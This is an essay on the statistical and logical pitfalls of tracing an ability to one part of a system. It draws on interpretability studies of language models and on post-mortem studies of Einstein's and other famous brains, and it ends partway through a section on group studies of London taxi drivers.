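# Inferring the Mechanism of an Ability from a Few Exceptional Cases, in Brains and in Neural Networks

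## How an ability gets traced to a part, in brains and in neural networks

Since the 1850s, anatomists have examined the preserved brains of famous people, including Albert Einstein, to try to explain their rare abilities. More recently, researchers in mechanistic interpretability have begun a similar search in artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. They examine the numbers inside a network to find the parts that produce a particular behaviour.

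Researchers in both fields often reason the same way. They examine a system that can do something few others can, find something unusual inside it, and conclude that the unusual feature produces the ability. This inference is sometimes right, but it is unreliable. Brian Burrell reviewed the history of the brain studies in *The Quest for Genius in Einstein's Brain* (Scientific American, 2015) and found this inference behind almost every claim to have located genius in the brain. Investigators who start out sure that geniuses are different will credit whichever oddity they find, and with enough measurements they will find one in anybody's brain.

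### The steps of the inference

Suppose a team trains twenty small language models, programs that continue a text one word at a time, and finds that one of them, Model 7, can add days to a date. When asked what date falls 45 days after 20 January, Model 7 answers 6 March, while the other nineteen models get most such questions wrong. The team searches Model 7's 50,000 internal units and finds that the output of unit 212 rises sharply whenever the answer falls in a later month than the starting date. The team calls unit 212 the rollover unit and announces that it has found how the model adds days to a date.

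Choosing an exceptional case can lead to mistakes. The team picked Model 7 because it showed a rare ability. If the test had only ten questions, the best of twenty models may just have been lucky, in which case there is no ability to explain. Model 7 may instead have memorised a table of dates. A system that is extreme in one respect also tends to differ from the rest in others. A famous scientist's brain comes from a person of a particular age, schooling and medical history, any of which could have affected the tissue.

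The team then has to decide what to measure and how. It could look at single units or groups of units, score them in several ways, set the threshold for "unusual" high or low, and word the questions differently. One complete set of these choices is called a specification. A team that fixes none of them in advance can try many specifications and report the one that worked. Testing many measures also creates a multiple comparisons problem, because some of the 50,000 units will look special by chance. If the team uses the same questions to pick unit 212 and to measure how closely it tracks the months, it is double dipping, and the measured effect will probably be too strong.

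Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against assuming that an ability sits at whatever level a method happens to inspect. They give the example of the prefrontal cortex, where researchers can still read information about a task from the activity of the population of cells after excluding those that individually respond to it. A team that examines only single units will attribute the ability to a single unit, even if thousands contribute to it.

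The next step is to compare the result with controls, which are cases that lack the ability, or lack any real mechanism, and go through the same analysis. The nineteen failed models are obvious controls here. If ten of them also have a rollover unit, unit 212 does not explain why Model 7 succeeds. A stricter control is a random-network baseline, in which the same analysis is run on a network with untrained or scrambled weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of several popular methods that gave plausible explanations even for such networks.

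The last step is to interpret the finding. The team decided that unit 212 "carries" into the next month, as a child carries the one, only after they had found the unit. This is a post hoc explanation, an account of why a structure matters that someone makes up after finding it. If unit 212 had instead gone quiet at month boundaries, the team could have said that it holds the month steady until the sum is done. An explanation that can be adjusted to fit either result gets little support from the one that occurred. It is also possible that unit 212 only responds to an answer that other parts have already worked out.

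Three faults account for much of this. Uncorrected searching means looking at many things and reporting the most striking one, without allowing for how many were examined. Missing controls means nobody checked whether the same finding appears where the ability is absent. Confirmation from one example means treating the case that suggested an explanation as proof of it, then extending the explanation to other cases. These faults make each other worse, because a wide search nearly always finds something, and without controls or a second case there is no way to rule out a false finding.

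### What there is to find inside a network

A neuron in a brain is a nerve cell, while a neuron in an artificial network is a unit that multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the results and outputs one number. Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation* gives an example in which a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and outputs 0.67. A neighbouring neuron has a negative sum, which a fixed rule turns into 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The numbers that a network computes for a given input are called its activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

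Most language models have a design called the transformer, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, lay out for newcomers. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Every layer adds to that list. If *h* is the list for a token after layer *l*, then

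*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l*−1) + *a*(*l*) + *f*(*l*)

where *a* comes from the attention heads and *f* from a block of neurons. An attention head moves information between tokens. The neurons transform what has arrived at one token. In Model 7, a head might bring "January" and "45" to the end of the question, and neurons in a later layer might combine them.

Single neurons often respond to several kinds of things, in both artificial and biological networks (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Unit 212, for example, might also respond to football scores. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they take to stand for a concept. The feature for "the answer is in March" could be a weighted mixture of 300 neurons, none of which stands for March on its own.

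The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. It is a second network, which researchers train to reproduce the activations of the first by way of a middle layer. As *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains, ordinary autoencoders squeeze the data through a narrow middle layer, whereas a sparse one has far more units in the middle than the layer it copies. Training keeps most of them at zero for any given input. The result is an approximate recipe for each set of activations:

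activations ≈ *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a feature direction, each *s* is that feature's strength on this input, and only a few strengths are above zero. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is strong and names the feature.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think performs a task. For Model 7, it might consist of two heads that fetch the month and the number of days, some neurons that add, and later parts that turn the total into a date. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the whole network's behaviour when run alone.

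Probes, ablation and activation patching are the standard tests. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a network's activations. If a probe can use the activations in layer 9 of Model 7 to predict which month the answer will be in, on questions that were not in the probe's training data, then layer 9 contains that information.

Ablation removes or overwrites a component to see what changes in the output. The team could set unit 212 to zero and count the wrong dates. A drop in accuracy is more informative when compared with a control, because removing almost any component might do damage. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) includes such a control for circuits in a model that writes children's stories. In the median case, ablating a circuit of 20 neurons cut the probability of the predicted word to 12% of its original value. For one of the prompts, ablating 11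 randomly chosen neurons left the probability at 99.8%.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses three runs. In the first, the network is asked for the date 45 days after 20 January (6 March), and in the second, for the date 45 days after 20 June (4 August). The third run repeats the January question but overwrites one component's activation with its value from the June run. If the answer moves from March towards August, that component can pass on information about the starting month.

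### Where the comparison with brains is weak

An anatomist with a preserved brain has one dead specimen, and can't watch it work on a problem or grow the same person again to see whether an odd fold comes back. Neural networks are easier to study, as the interpretability researcher Chris Olah explains in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every neuron without noise on as many inputs as they like, read every connection and its strength, and delete neurons or rewrite parts of the network. Other laboratories can also examine exactly the same neuron, whereas neuroscientists who report an interesting cell soon lose access to it.

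So people who study networks don't have several of the excuses that are fair for anatomists. Anyone with a copy of Model 7 could test unit 212 on a million questions, switch it off, and retrain the model from a different random start to see whether a rollover unit appears again. Claims about a network that depend on one model, a handful of prompts and no controls are usually the result of limited time or money.

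Retraining a large model is very expensive, though, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that outsiders may be unable to probe a model that its owner offers only through an API, an interface that takes in questions and returns answers. Brains are also easier to study in some ways. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), artificial networks seem to store information in a denser and more tangled way than brains do, and they have no biological inheritance or developmental constraints. Human brains grow to a common plan, so an anatomist can expect to find the same region in roughly the same place in each, but unit 212 in a retrained Model 7 need not correspond to anything in the original. Rai and colleagues treat it as an open question how far different models form similar features and circuits.

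Complete access also makes it easier to search for a pattern without correcting for the number of comparisons. An anatomist may have a few dozen measurements to search, while the team with Model 7 can search 50,000 units, every combination of them, and as many prompts as it chooses to write.

### Three claims of different strength

"Unit 212 is unusual in Model 7" is a claim about a difference. "Unit 212 affects whether Model 7 adds dates correctly" describes cause and effect in one system, while "Unit 212 is how language models add dates" describes the mechanism of an ability in general. Each claim needs evidence that the one before it does not, but people easily move from one to the next, often within a single abstract.

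A comparison with controls can support the first claim, but the second needs an intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate the difference with refusal, a model's declining to answer a harmful request. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, this shows only that the information is there. An earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. If editing the layer changes how often the model refuses, the layer matters under the conditions of the test. But this doesn't show that it is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

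The third claim is much harder to support, partly because an intervention can mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case in which a patch changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using before. If a network has a backup route, ablating a part it does use may change nothing. Méloux and colleagues point out that when two parallel routes are each enough to produce the answer, a circuit containing either one alone will pass a faithfulness test. The mechanism is then not identifiable, meaning that the available evidence fits more than one explanation, and more data of the same kind will not fix this. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation a part is supposed to perform, then work out which quantities should change under an intervention and which should stay the same.

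Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and judged that five treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim, without stating the assumptions under which the score would support it. Three more did so in part. None had a section setting out its assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, so the counts may not represent the whole field. Their follow-up on 30 papers is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section on assumptions would rarely appear.

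In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that two language models represent the months as a circle in their activations, and the days of the week as another. They interpreted the circles as something the models use to compute. A natural guess is that such a model works out "six months after August" by moving six places round the circle of months.

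*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested that guess on Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model. Probes found the circle at the word "August". But the model combines the month and the number at the end of the question, in layer 18, and the probes found no reliable circle at that position until layers 22 to 25. Patching suggested a different method. When the researchers copied activations from the sum 6+8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, it tended to answer 14 (or, oddly, 114). The model seems to treat August as 8, add 6 in ordinary base ten, and only then convert 14 into February.

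Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on months from 81% to 37%. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero cut it only to 78%, so the damage doesn't come simply from removing neurons. Guessing would score about 8%, well below 37%, so other parts of the model must also contribute. This is strong evidence for the second claim, in one model. On the third claim, the researchers write that they cannot assume the mechanism exists in any other model, and they have not yet worked out how Llama gets from 14 to February.

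## Post-mortem studies of single famous brains

Anatomists can't switch off part of a preserved brain to see what changes, so the strength of their evidence depends almost entirely on the controls and on whether they would have noticed the same oddity in the brain of someone who wasn't famous.

### The brain in Gauss's jar

Rudolf Wagner, a physiologist at the University of Göttingen, introduced the practice of studying the brains of distinguished people after death. Earlier anatomists had mostly measured a brain's total weight and volume. In two studies, published in 1860 and 1862, Wagner also compared the folds on the surface, which his lithographers drew with unusual precision. Schweizer, Helms and Frahm (2014), in *Revisiting a historic human brain with magnetic resonance imaging*, re-examined one of these brains, which had been attributed to the wrong man.

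In this brain, a rare bridge of tissue crosses the central sulcus, the long groove that separates the frontal lobe from the parietal lobe behind it. The groove normally runs down the side of the brain without a break. In his caption, Wagner identified the brain as that of Conrad Heinrich Fuchs, a Göttingen physician who died in 1855, the same year as the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. Both brains went into the university's collection, and at some point people began to mistake Fuchs's for Gauss's. The mistake probably lasted a long time. It came to light when an MRI scan of the supposed Gauss brain showed the bridge, and Wagner's labelled drawings then established which brain was which.

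One wrong label among a hundred brains would barely change an average, but in a study of one brain it means that all the data come from the wrong person. The bridge would also have been a tempting explanation of mathematical genius because it is rare. Heschl, an anatomist at Vienna's general hospital, found one in only six of 1,087 brains, and the frequency was about 0.6% across the studies that Schweizer and colleagues collected. It generally causes no neurological symptoms.

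Wagner's description of the folds was also hard to reconcile with his drawing. He described bridges on both sides, but in the drawing the right-hand bridge crosses the groove behind the central sulcus, which is interrupted in about 40% of right hemispheres. The new scans revealed a second connection in the right central sulcus that ends just below the surface, and Wagner may have seen it when he examined the brain directly. Schweizer and colleagues could check this because the brain was still whole.

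After Lenin died in 1924, the Soviet government invited Oskar Vogt, a German neurologist, to Moscow, and he examined slices of Lenin's brain under a microscope. He reported that pyramidal cells, neurons that connect different areas, were larger and more numerous in the third layer of the cortex than in any brain he had seen before. He thought these cells explained Lenin's quickness in linking ideas. He compared Lenin's brain with others he had examined, not with a matched group, and he knew whose tissue he was looking at.

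### Counting Einstein's cells

Albert Einstein died in April 1955, aged 76. Thomas Harvey, the pathologist who carried out the autopsy, kept the brain and photographed it, then took it to Philadelphia, where a former teacher helped him divide it into 240 blocks. Harvey gave sets of microscope slides to leading neuropathologists. The clinical neurologist Frederick Lepore writes in *Einstein's Brain* that the only finding they reported to Harvey was that the brain was normal for its age. By 1978 nobody had published anything on it.

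Marian Diamond and colleagues published the first result in 1985. They counted neurons and glia (cells that support neurons and help to regulate their connections) in Einstein's brain and in the brains of 11 men, whom Lepore describes as former patients of Veterans' Administration hospitals. They did this in four places: area 9 in the frontal lobe and area 39 in the lower parietal lobe, on each side. In left area 39, Einstein had significantly fewer neurons per glial cell than the controls (*t* = 2.62, with 9 degrees of freedom), where *t* is the size of the difference relative to the variation among the controls. The degrees of freedom should be one less than the number of controls, so one man is probably missing from this comparison. There was no significant difference in the other three places. Diamond's team suggested that the extra glia might reflect heavy use of that tissue in Einstein's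 conceptual thinking.

*Neuromythology of Einstein's Brain* (Hines, 2014) reviewed the whole literature and concluded that none of it supports a link between the structure of Einstein's brain and his intellect. *The Myth of Einstein's Brain* (Neuroskeptic, 2014) quotes the review's main arguments at length. Hines points out that Diamond's team gave results only for the ratio of neurons to glia, although their paper makes clear that they had examined at least six other measures: the numbers of neurons, of all glia and of two kinds of glia, and the ratio of neurons to each kind. Seven measures in four parts of the brain make 28 comparisons, so one significant result could easily be due to chance.

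The 28 comparisons overlap because the ratios are calculated from the counts, so the risk of a false finding is lower than it would be with 28 independent tests. But the result is doubtful even if only the four published tests count. The usual correction for four tests requires a *p* value below 0.0125, and a *t* of 2.62 gives a *p* value of about 0.028.

In 1996 Anderson and Harvey compared Einstein's right frontal cortex with that of five elderly controls. Einstein's cortex was thinner but held about the same number of neurons per unit of surface area, so the neurons lay closer together. Anderson and Harvey presented this difference as a possible clue to genius, but it is hard to interpret because cortex thins with age. Einstein was 76 when he died, and Falk, Lepore and Noe, in *The cerebral cortex of Albert Einstein* (2013), list his thin cortex among the normal signs of ageing.

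A later microscope study, from 1997, reported more glia per neuron in both of Einstein's temporal lobes, and another, from 2006, reported that his astrocytes, a kind of glial cell, had larger branches. Neither repeated Diamond's measurement on new material. In Hines's view, the microscope studies found essentially no differences between Einstein and the controls.

Selection is also a problem. Falk and colleagues count at least 18 investigators who received tissue or photographs from Harvey, but only six peer-reviewed publications by 2012. Harvey co-authored four of them. People who looked at the slides and saw an ordinary brain had little to publish, so the six papers probably make the brain seem more unusual than it was. Burrell observes in Scientific American that each report on Einstein's brain presents a different feature as the possible source of his brilliance.

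### Fifteen per cent wider

The best-known study is *The Exceptional Brain of Albert Einstein* (Witelson, Kigar and Harvey, 1999). Witelson and her colleagues knew that earlier anatomists had usually had no normal brains for comparison and no hypothesis in advance, and had relied on brain weight, which was uninformative. The novel ​ists Ivan Turgenev and Anatole France, for example, had brains weighing 2,012 and 1,017 grams.

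Their own design was an improvement. The controls were the brains of 35 men from a collection at McMaster University. The men were all volunteers who had taken psychological tests before they died, and their average IQ was 116, so the team was comparing Einstein with fairly able people. To compare the pattern of folds, they also used 56 women's brains. The team predicted that Einstein's parietal lobes would differ, because spatial and mathematical thinking depend heavily on the rear of these lobes. Einstein had said that he thought in images, some "visual" and some "muscular", rather than in words. The team would count a measurement as different if it lay at least two standard deviations (SDs, the usual measure of spread) from the control average.

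Most measurements did not differ from those of the control brains. The exceptions were mainly in the parietal lobes, where each hemisphere was one centimetre, or 15%, wider than average. The parietal operculum, a patch of cortex near the end of the Sylvian fissure (the deep groove along the side of the brain), appeared to be missing on both sides. The last column below gives the distance from the control average, calculated from the published figures.

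| Measure | Einstein | Control average (SD) | Distance in SDs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Width of each hemisphere, cm | 7.5 | 6.5 (0.5) | 2.0 |
| Width ÷ height, left hemisphere | 0.84 | 0.70 (0.07) | 2.0 |
| Width ÷ height, right hemisphere | 0.86 | 0.69 (0.07) | 2.4 |
| Width ÷ length, whole brain | 0.89 | 0.77 (0.06) | 2.0 |
| Left parietal operculum, cm² | 0 | 6.1 (3.4) | 1.8 |
| Right parietal operculum, cm² | 0 | 3.6 (2.1) | 1.7 |
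| Fresh brain weight, g | 1,230 | 1,400 (118) | 1.4 |
| Area of corpus callosum, cm² | 6.8 | 7.0 (0.9) | 0.2 |

The width only just reaches the threshold, and it appears in the table more than once because both kinds of ratio use it. A wide brain of normal height and length will therefore be unusual on all of these measures. The missing operculum doesn't reach the threshold, because the operculum's size varies so much among ordinary men that zero is less than two standard deviations from the average. The team marked it as different anyway because they had seen no other brain without one, which is a reasonable argument but not the rule they had set. They made 45 comparisons in total, counting left and right separately, with a rule that would flag roughly one measurement in twenty in an ordinary brain.

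The controls' ages are another weakness. The controls were 57 on average, and only eight were 65 or older. The team used this older subgroup for measures they knew to change with age, such as brain weight. They also mention that part of Einstein's frontal lobe differed in size, which might be related to his unusual speech development, and promise to report it elsewhere. Yet they begin their discussion by stating that his brain was within normal limits except for the parietal lobes.

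The explanation was that the rear of the parietal lobes had grown early and large, which pushed the end of the Sylvian fissure forward and kept the operculum from developing. As a result, no groove divided the supramarginal gyrus, a ridge in the lower parietal lobe. An undivided ridge might hold an unusually large and well-connected network, which might help with spatial and mathematical thought. The measurements bear only on the early steps of this explanation.

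Having a hypothesis in advance helped less than it might have, because the team predicted only that the parietal lobes "might show anatomical differences", without saying which. A wide lobe, a narrow one or one with a piece missing would all have fit the prediction. The team then took a missing piece as evidence that the rest of the lobe was enlarged.

Their soundest conclusion is that exceptional intellect does not require a heavy brain, since Einstein's was no heavier than the controls'. One case is enough to show this, because a single counterexample can refute a general rule. Einstein's brain had probably lost some weight by age 76. Falk and colleagues corrected for age and got about 1,350 grams, which is still unremarkable, though they consider the correction conservative.

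### Was the operculum missing?

The postcentral sulcus is a groove that runs down the side of the brain towards the Sylvian fissure. In most people the end of the fissure turns upward behind the sulcus, and Witelson and colleagues called the patch of cortex between the two the parietal operculum. In Harvey's photographs, the sulcus and the fissure seemed to meet on both sides of the brain. By that definition, the operculum was missing if they met, even if parietal cortex still folded over the area beneath, and "operculum" (Latin for a lid) usually refers to this overlying cortex.

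The neuroscientist Albert Galaburda objected in a letter to *The Lancet* the same year. According to Lepore, he held that the operculum was present and that the lower parietal lobe was therefore not enlarged. Witelson, Kigar and Harvey (1999) replied in *Albert Einstein's brain* that Galaburda had mistaken a different groove for the postcentral sulcus. They disagreed about what to call the grooves in a photograph, and neither side could settle the matter by looking inside the brain, because Harvey had cut it up 44 years earlier.

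In 2009 the anthropologist Dean Falk agreed that the grooves met but sided with Galaburda on the left operculum. Falk also suggested that the meeting of the grooves, which seemed to split a language area, might be related to Einstein's late speech. Another team had scored 58 ordinary brains and found that the grooves met in eight right hemispheres and one left, but never on both sides of the same brain.

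In 2010, Harvey's estate gave more photographs to the National Museum of Health and Medicine. Falk, Lepore and Noe studied 14 of them, most taken from unusual angles. One, with the front of the brain turned towards the camera, gives a view down into the left Sylvian fissure. The fissure ends behind the postcentral sulcus, with a sunken piece of the supramarginal gyrus between them. So the grooves do not meet, and the operculum is present. Falk and colleagues state that the earlier reports were wrong, including Falk's own, which had linked the supposed pattern to Einstein's late speech.

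The evidence is better for the left side than for the right, where the photograph is less clear and Falk and colleagues argue from the similar pattern on the surface. Their correction does not affect the 15% difference in width, which was measured separately, but they reject the claim that the brain was unusually spherical. Witelson's team had also found the parietal lobes unusually symmetrical, because the left one was as large as a right one usually is. Falk and colleagues found them clearly asymmetrical, with the lower part larger on the left and the upper part larger on the right.

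Falk and colleagues nevertheless consider it reasonable that extraordinary parietal lobes helped Einstein with spatial and mathematical thinking. They may have, but measuring the lobes is a weak test of the idea if both symmetrical and asymmetrical lobes count in its favour. One of the asymmetries is also not unusual, since Falk and colleagues cite a study of 142 healthy adults in whom the same part of the lower parietal lobe was larger on the left.

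*Different brain structures associated with artistic and scientific creativity*, a 2017 imaging paper, repeats the claim that Einstein had no parietal operculum, although that claim had already been corrected. It also credits Diamond's team with finding more neurons as well as more glia.

### An atlas as the control group

Falk and colleagues then described the entire surface of Einstein's cortex and found unusual features in every lobe. The right frontal lobe has four main ridges rather than the usual three. The precentral sulcus, a groove that is usually split into two or more pieces, is continuous on both sides. They concluded that his prefrontal cortex was "extraordinary" and may have contributed to his thought experiments.

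Their 85 control brains came from two published collections, 60 from Connolly (1950) and 25 from an atlas by Ono and colleagues (1990). Neither source gives ages, and the atlas doesn't give sex. In an HCPLive interview, *Differentiating Between the Brain of a Genius*, Lepore says that the surface of every lobe differs from the standard anatomy in the atlases, and adds that "we have no other ones to go with."

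A comparison with 85 brains can show that a feature is uncommon, but not how uncommon. The atlas covers only 25 brains, so a pattern listed in 4% of left hemispheres was found in one brain, and a pattern listed at 0% may be missing only because the collection is small. An atlas of that size would most likely contain no example of the bridge that Wagner drew in Fuchs's brain. The continuous precentral sulcus is more clearly uncommon, since it appears in none of the atlas's 48 scored hemispheres and in only two of the 60 that Connolly illustrates. Even so, it has no known connection to ability in physics.

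The more serious gap is that nobody examined an ordinary brain in the same way. The paper's key has more than 90 labels, and many of the structures have several features to record, such as length, branches, breaks and connections with neighbours. Many of the features in Einstein's brain turned out to be common variants. To learn whether he had more rare variants than usual, Falk would have had to examine photographs of ordinary people's brains with equal care and without knowing whose they were.

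In 2015, Kevin Weiner used the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, to examine what a deviation from an average brain can mean. In Einstein's left hemisphere, the groove beside this ridge is in two pieces, and a strip of cortex connects the ridge to its neighbour through the gap. Falk and colleagues call the groove "typically" continuous, but a typical brain is a composite, and most real brains differ from it somewhere. Lepore quotes Harvey's own dissection manual, *The Isocortex of Man*, on the "bewildering variety" of grooves in the parietal lobe, where investigators have looked hardest for signs of genius. A departure from the average becomes informative when researchers know how often it occurs and whether people who have it differ in any ability from people who don't.

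### The corpus callosum

In 2014, Weiwei Men and colleagues, including Falk, published a study of Einstein's corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Grens reports in *Einstein's Brilliant Connections* that they measured it in the museum's photographs and compared it with MRI scans of 67 right-handed men, 15 in their seventies and 52 in their twenties. Using two age groups was a good idea, since an old man with a thick callosum may simply have aged well.

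Popular Science's *Einstein May Have Had An Unusually Well-Connected Brain* reports that Einstein's corpus callosum was thicker than the older men's in many places, but thicker than the younger men's in only a few. *Assessment of the corpus callosum size in male individuals with high intelligence* reports that it was also longer than the younger men's, but not longer than the older men's.

Witelson's team had found nothing unusual about Einstein's corpus callosum. Its area was 6.8 square centimetres, compared with an average of 7.0 in the controls. Both findings could be right, because one study measured area, the other measured thickness at particular points, and they used different controls. In a note to their table, Witelson's team add that the callosum shrinks with age and tends to be larger in people who are not consistently right-handed. Allowing for Einstein's age and his hand preference,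 which they thought was mixed, they predicted an area of 5.9 square centimetres, which would make his rather large.

Whether Einstein's corpus callosum was ordinary or large therefore depends on the adjustment. His handedness is also disputed, since Falk and colleagues describe him as right-handed. Men's team also compared photographs of a preserved brain with MRI scans, and preservation can alter a brain's dimensions. Studies of larger groups have had conflicting results on whether a thicker callosum goes with higher intelligence, so it is unclear what a thick one would explain.

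### Explanations nobody would have predicted

Hines's other main objection is to how the investigators interpreted the differences they found. Falk and colleagues describe an "extraordinary expansion" of the areas of Einstein's left hemisphere that normally serve the face and tongue. They admit that this is difficult to interpret, but find it interesting that Einstein described the elements of his thought as partly muscular. Hines argues that no one who read that description would have predicted an enlarged face and tongue area.

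Other interpretations of the same strip of cortex support Hines. In *An Old Brain with New Tricks*, a commentary on Falk's 2009 study, Spicer and Platek (2010) suggest that an extra groove there might correspond to musical ability and a good ear. They also repeat a suggestion that the strip's widening partly accounts for Einstein's language difficulties. The same few square centimetres have thus been linked to a talent for music, a difficulty with words and a style of thinking about physics. Einstein's life is so well documented that researchers can match an enlargement almost anywhere in his brain to one of his traits.

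One feature of Einstein's brain has a better explanation, though it concerns his violin playing rather than his physics. The right side has a prominent knob in the area that controls the left hand, which Falk attributes to years of violin practice. A group study had already found such knobs in right-handed string players, so the link did not come from Einstein's own case. The explanation could also have failed, for instance if the larger knob had been on the left.

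Lepore's essay, written some years before he joined Falk's project, argues on different grounds against calling Einstein a "parietal genius". People who are blind from an early age and read Braille come to use part of their visual cortex for touch, so in effect their parietal lobes have expanded, yet they are not known to be especially good at theoretical physics. The comparison is loose, because recruiting other tissue is not the same as having a large parietal lobe. Lepore also cites a man with severe hydrocephalus who had an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics, although his layer of brain tissue was about a millimetre thick where most people have 4.5 centimetres. If that report is accurate, some mathematical ability can survive a drastic change in the brain's overall shape, which should reduce confidence that an extra centimetre of width explains Einstein's ability.

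### How much the authors claimed

Researchers who studied famous brains were often more careful than their critics allow. Witelson's team wrote that their report "clearly does not resolve" the question of how brain anatomy relates to intelligence, and presented it as a source of hypotheses. Falk and colleagues say in their abstract that they interpret the unusual features tentatively. *Einstein's Brain*, a Scientific American interview with Falk, acknowledges that some of the interpretations are speculative. The headlines were bolder. When Witelson's paper came out, the *New York Times* announced that the key to intellect might lie in the folds of Einstein's brain.

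Falk's team also matched the unusual features to Harvey's numbered blocks, so that others can find the corresponding slides and check the team's work. Block 117, for instance, contains a half-hidden fold near Broca's area, a region involved in speech. Oxford University Press (2013), the journal's publisher, said the features suggested hypotheses that others might explore in the slides. This is a fair use of a single case, though it doesn't fit well with words like "extraordinary" in the same paper.

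Hines proposed checking the microscope findings by showing qualified observers unlabeled slides of Einstein's brain and of average brains and asking them to tell which were which. If they couldn't, the reported differences would look like wishful thinking.

Observers in the test might recognise Harvey's slides by their colour or condition, since the slides date from the 1950s and there is no agreement about which stains he used. The control slides would have to match in age, stain and preparation. Even a clear success would show only that Einstein's tissue was distinguishable, which may be true of anybody's. It would also help to run the same test with the brain of an unknown 76-year-old. If observers could pick out that brain just as easily, the difference would have nothing to do with genius.

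Witelson's team predicted that the anatomy of the parietal cortex should be related to spatial ability in people generally. Researchers can test this without Einstein's brain, by scanning the brains of many living people and giving them tests of spatial ability.

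## Group studies of people with rare abilities

Studying a group of people who share an ability gives better evidence than studying one famous brain, because individual quirks mostly average out and researchers can choose controls of the same age and background. Living people can also take tests and be scanned again. But a difference between the group and the controls has at least two possible explanations. The members may have had unusual brains to begin with, or years of practice may have changed ordinary ones.

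### London taxi drivers

To get a licence, London taxi drivers must learn roughly 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station, along with thousands of places of interest. Trainees call this "the Knowledge", and it usually takes them three to four years.

In 2000, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues compared MRI scans of 16 licensed London taxi drivers with scans of 50 men who didn't drive taxis. The groups differed in the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that is important for memory and navigation. The drivers had more grey matter (the tissue that contains most nerve cell bodies) at the back of the hippocampus and less at the front. Their experience ranged from 18 months to 42 years, according to Memory Key's *Latest London taxi driver study shows brain changes driven by learning* (2012). *Occupational Neuroplasticity in the Human Brain*, a review of such studies,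 reports that the longer a man had been driving a taxi, the larger the back tended to be and the smaller the front.

This pattern suggests that practice changes the hippocampus, but there are other explanations. Men whose brains suit the work may stay in it longer. Sitting in heavy traffic all day could also affect taxi drivers in ways unrelated to navigation. To control for the traffic, *London taxi drivers and bus drivers* (Maguire, Woollett and Spiers, 2006) compares taxi drivers with bus drivers, who drive just as much but follow fixed routes. The taxi drivers still had more grey matter at the back of the hippocampus and less at the front than the bus drivers. They were also worse at learning new visual and spatial information.

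Bus drivers are a good control group for taxi drivers because they do almost the same job without the same knowledge of the streets. But nobody had scanned the taxi drivers before they learned the streets, so their brains might already have been different.

### Scanning people before they learn

Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, scanned 79 men who were just starting their training, and 31 controls. Three to four years later they scanned 39 trainees who had qualified, 20 who had failed or given up, and all the controls.

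At the first scan, the men who later qualified as London taxi drivers did not differ significantly from the unsuccessful trainees or the controls anywhere in the brain, even at a lenient threshold with no correction for multiple comparisons. By the second scan, the men who qualified had gained grey matter in the posterior hippocampus on both sides, while the other two groups showed no significant change. A single scan can't show whether a larger posterior hippocampus is a cause of the ability or an effect of practice, but these two scans showed that the difference developed during training.

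Scores on the memory tests changed in a similar way. The groups performed alike at the start. After qualifying, the new drivers were better than the controls at judging distances between London landmarks, but worse at recalling a complicated drawing half an hour after seeing it. Licensed drivers in earlier studies had shown the same weakness. However, the front of the hippocampus had not shrunk, and Woollett and Maguire speculate that it shrinks later.

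Woollett and Maguire tested each group's change separately, but they needed to compare the two changes directly. A significant change in 39 people and a non-significant one in 20 don't establish that the groups changed by different amounts. The smaller group gave them less chance of detecting the same growth. They report that the growth was evident in every man who qualified, but this is double dipping, because they measured it at the points where the scans had already shown the clearest growth.

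The first scan could also have missed a difference in the starting volume of the hippocampus. With groups of 39 and 20, a rough calculation suggests that the researchers needed a difference of about one standard deviation to have an 80% chance of detecting it at their threshold, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

Who qualified was also not random. Successful trainees studied for about 35 hours a week and unsuccessful ones for about 17. Multiplying these figures by the average length of training gives roughly 5,800 hours for those who qualified and 2,600 for those who didn't. The growth might therefore depend on the hours of study rather than on mastering the map. Woollett and Maguire also allow that the men who qualified may have been born with brains that change more readily. Practice would then still cause the growth, but only in some people. An inherited trait would help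 to explain who gets the ability.

Random assignment would remove this problem. In *Newly trained navigation and verbal memory skills in humans elicit changes*, Zheng, Boogaart and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned young adults to one of three programmes, each with ten two-hour sessions. In the final sample, 27 learned their way around a virtual city, 27 practised memorising word lists, and 21 watched videos about memory and navigation. The researchers preregistered their predictions about the hippocampus.

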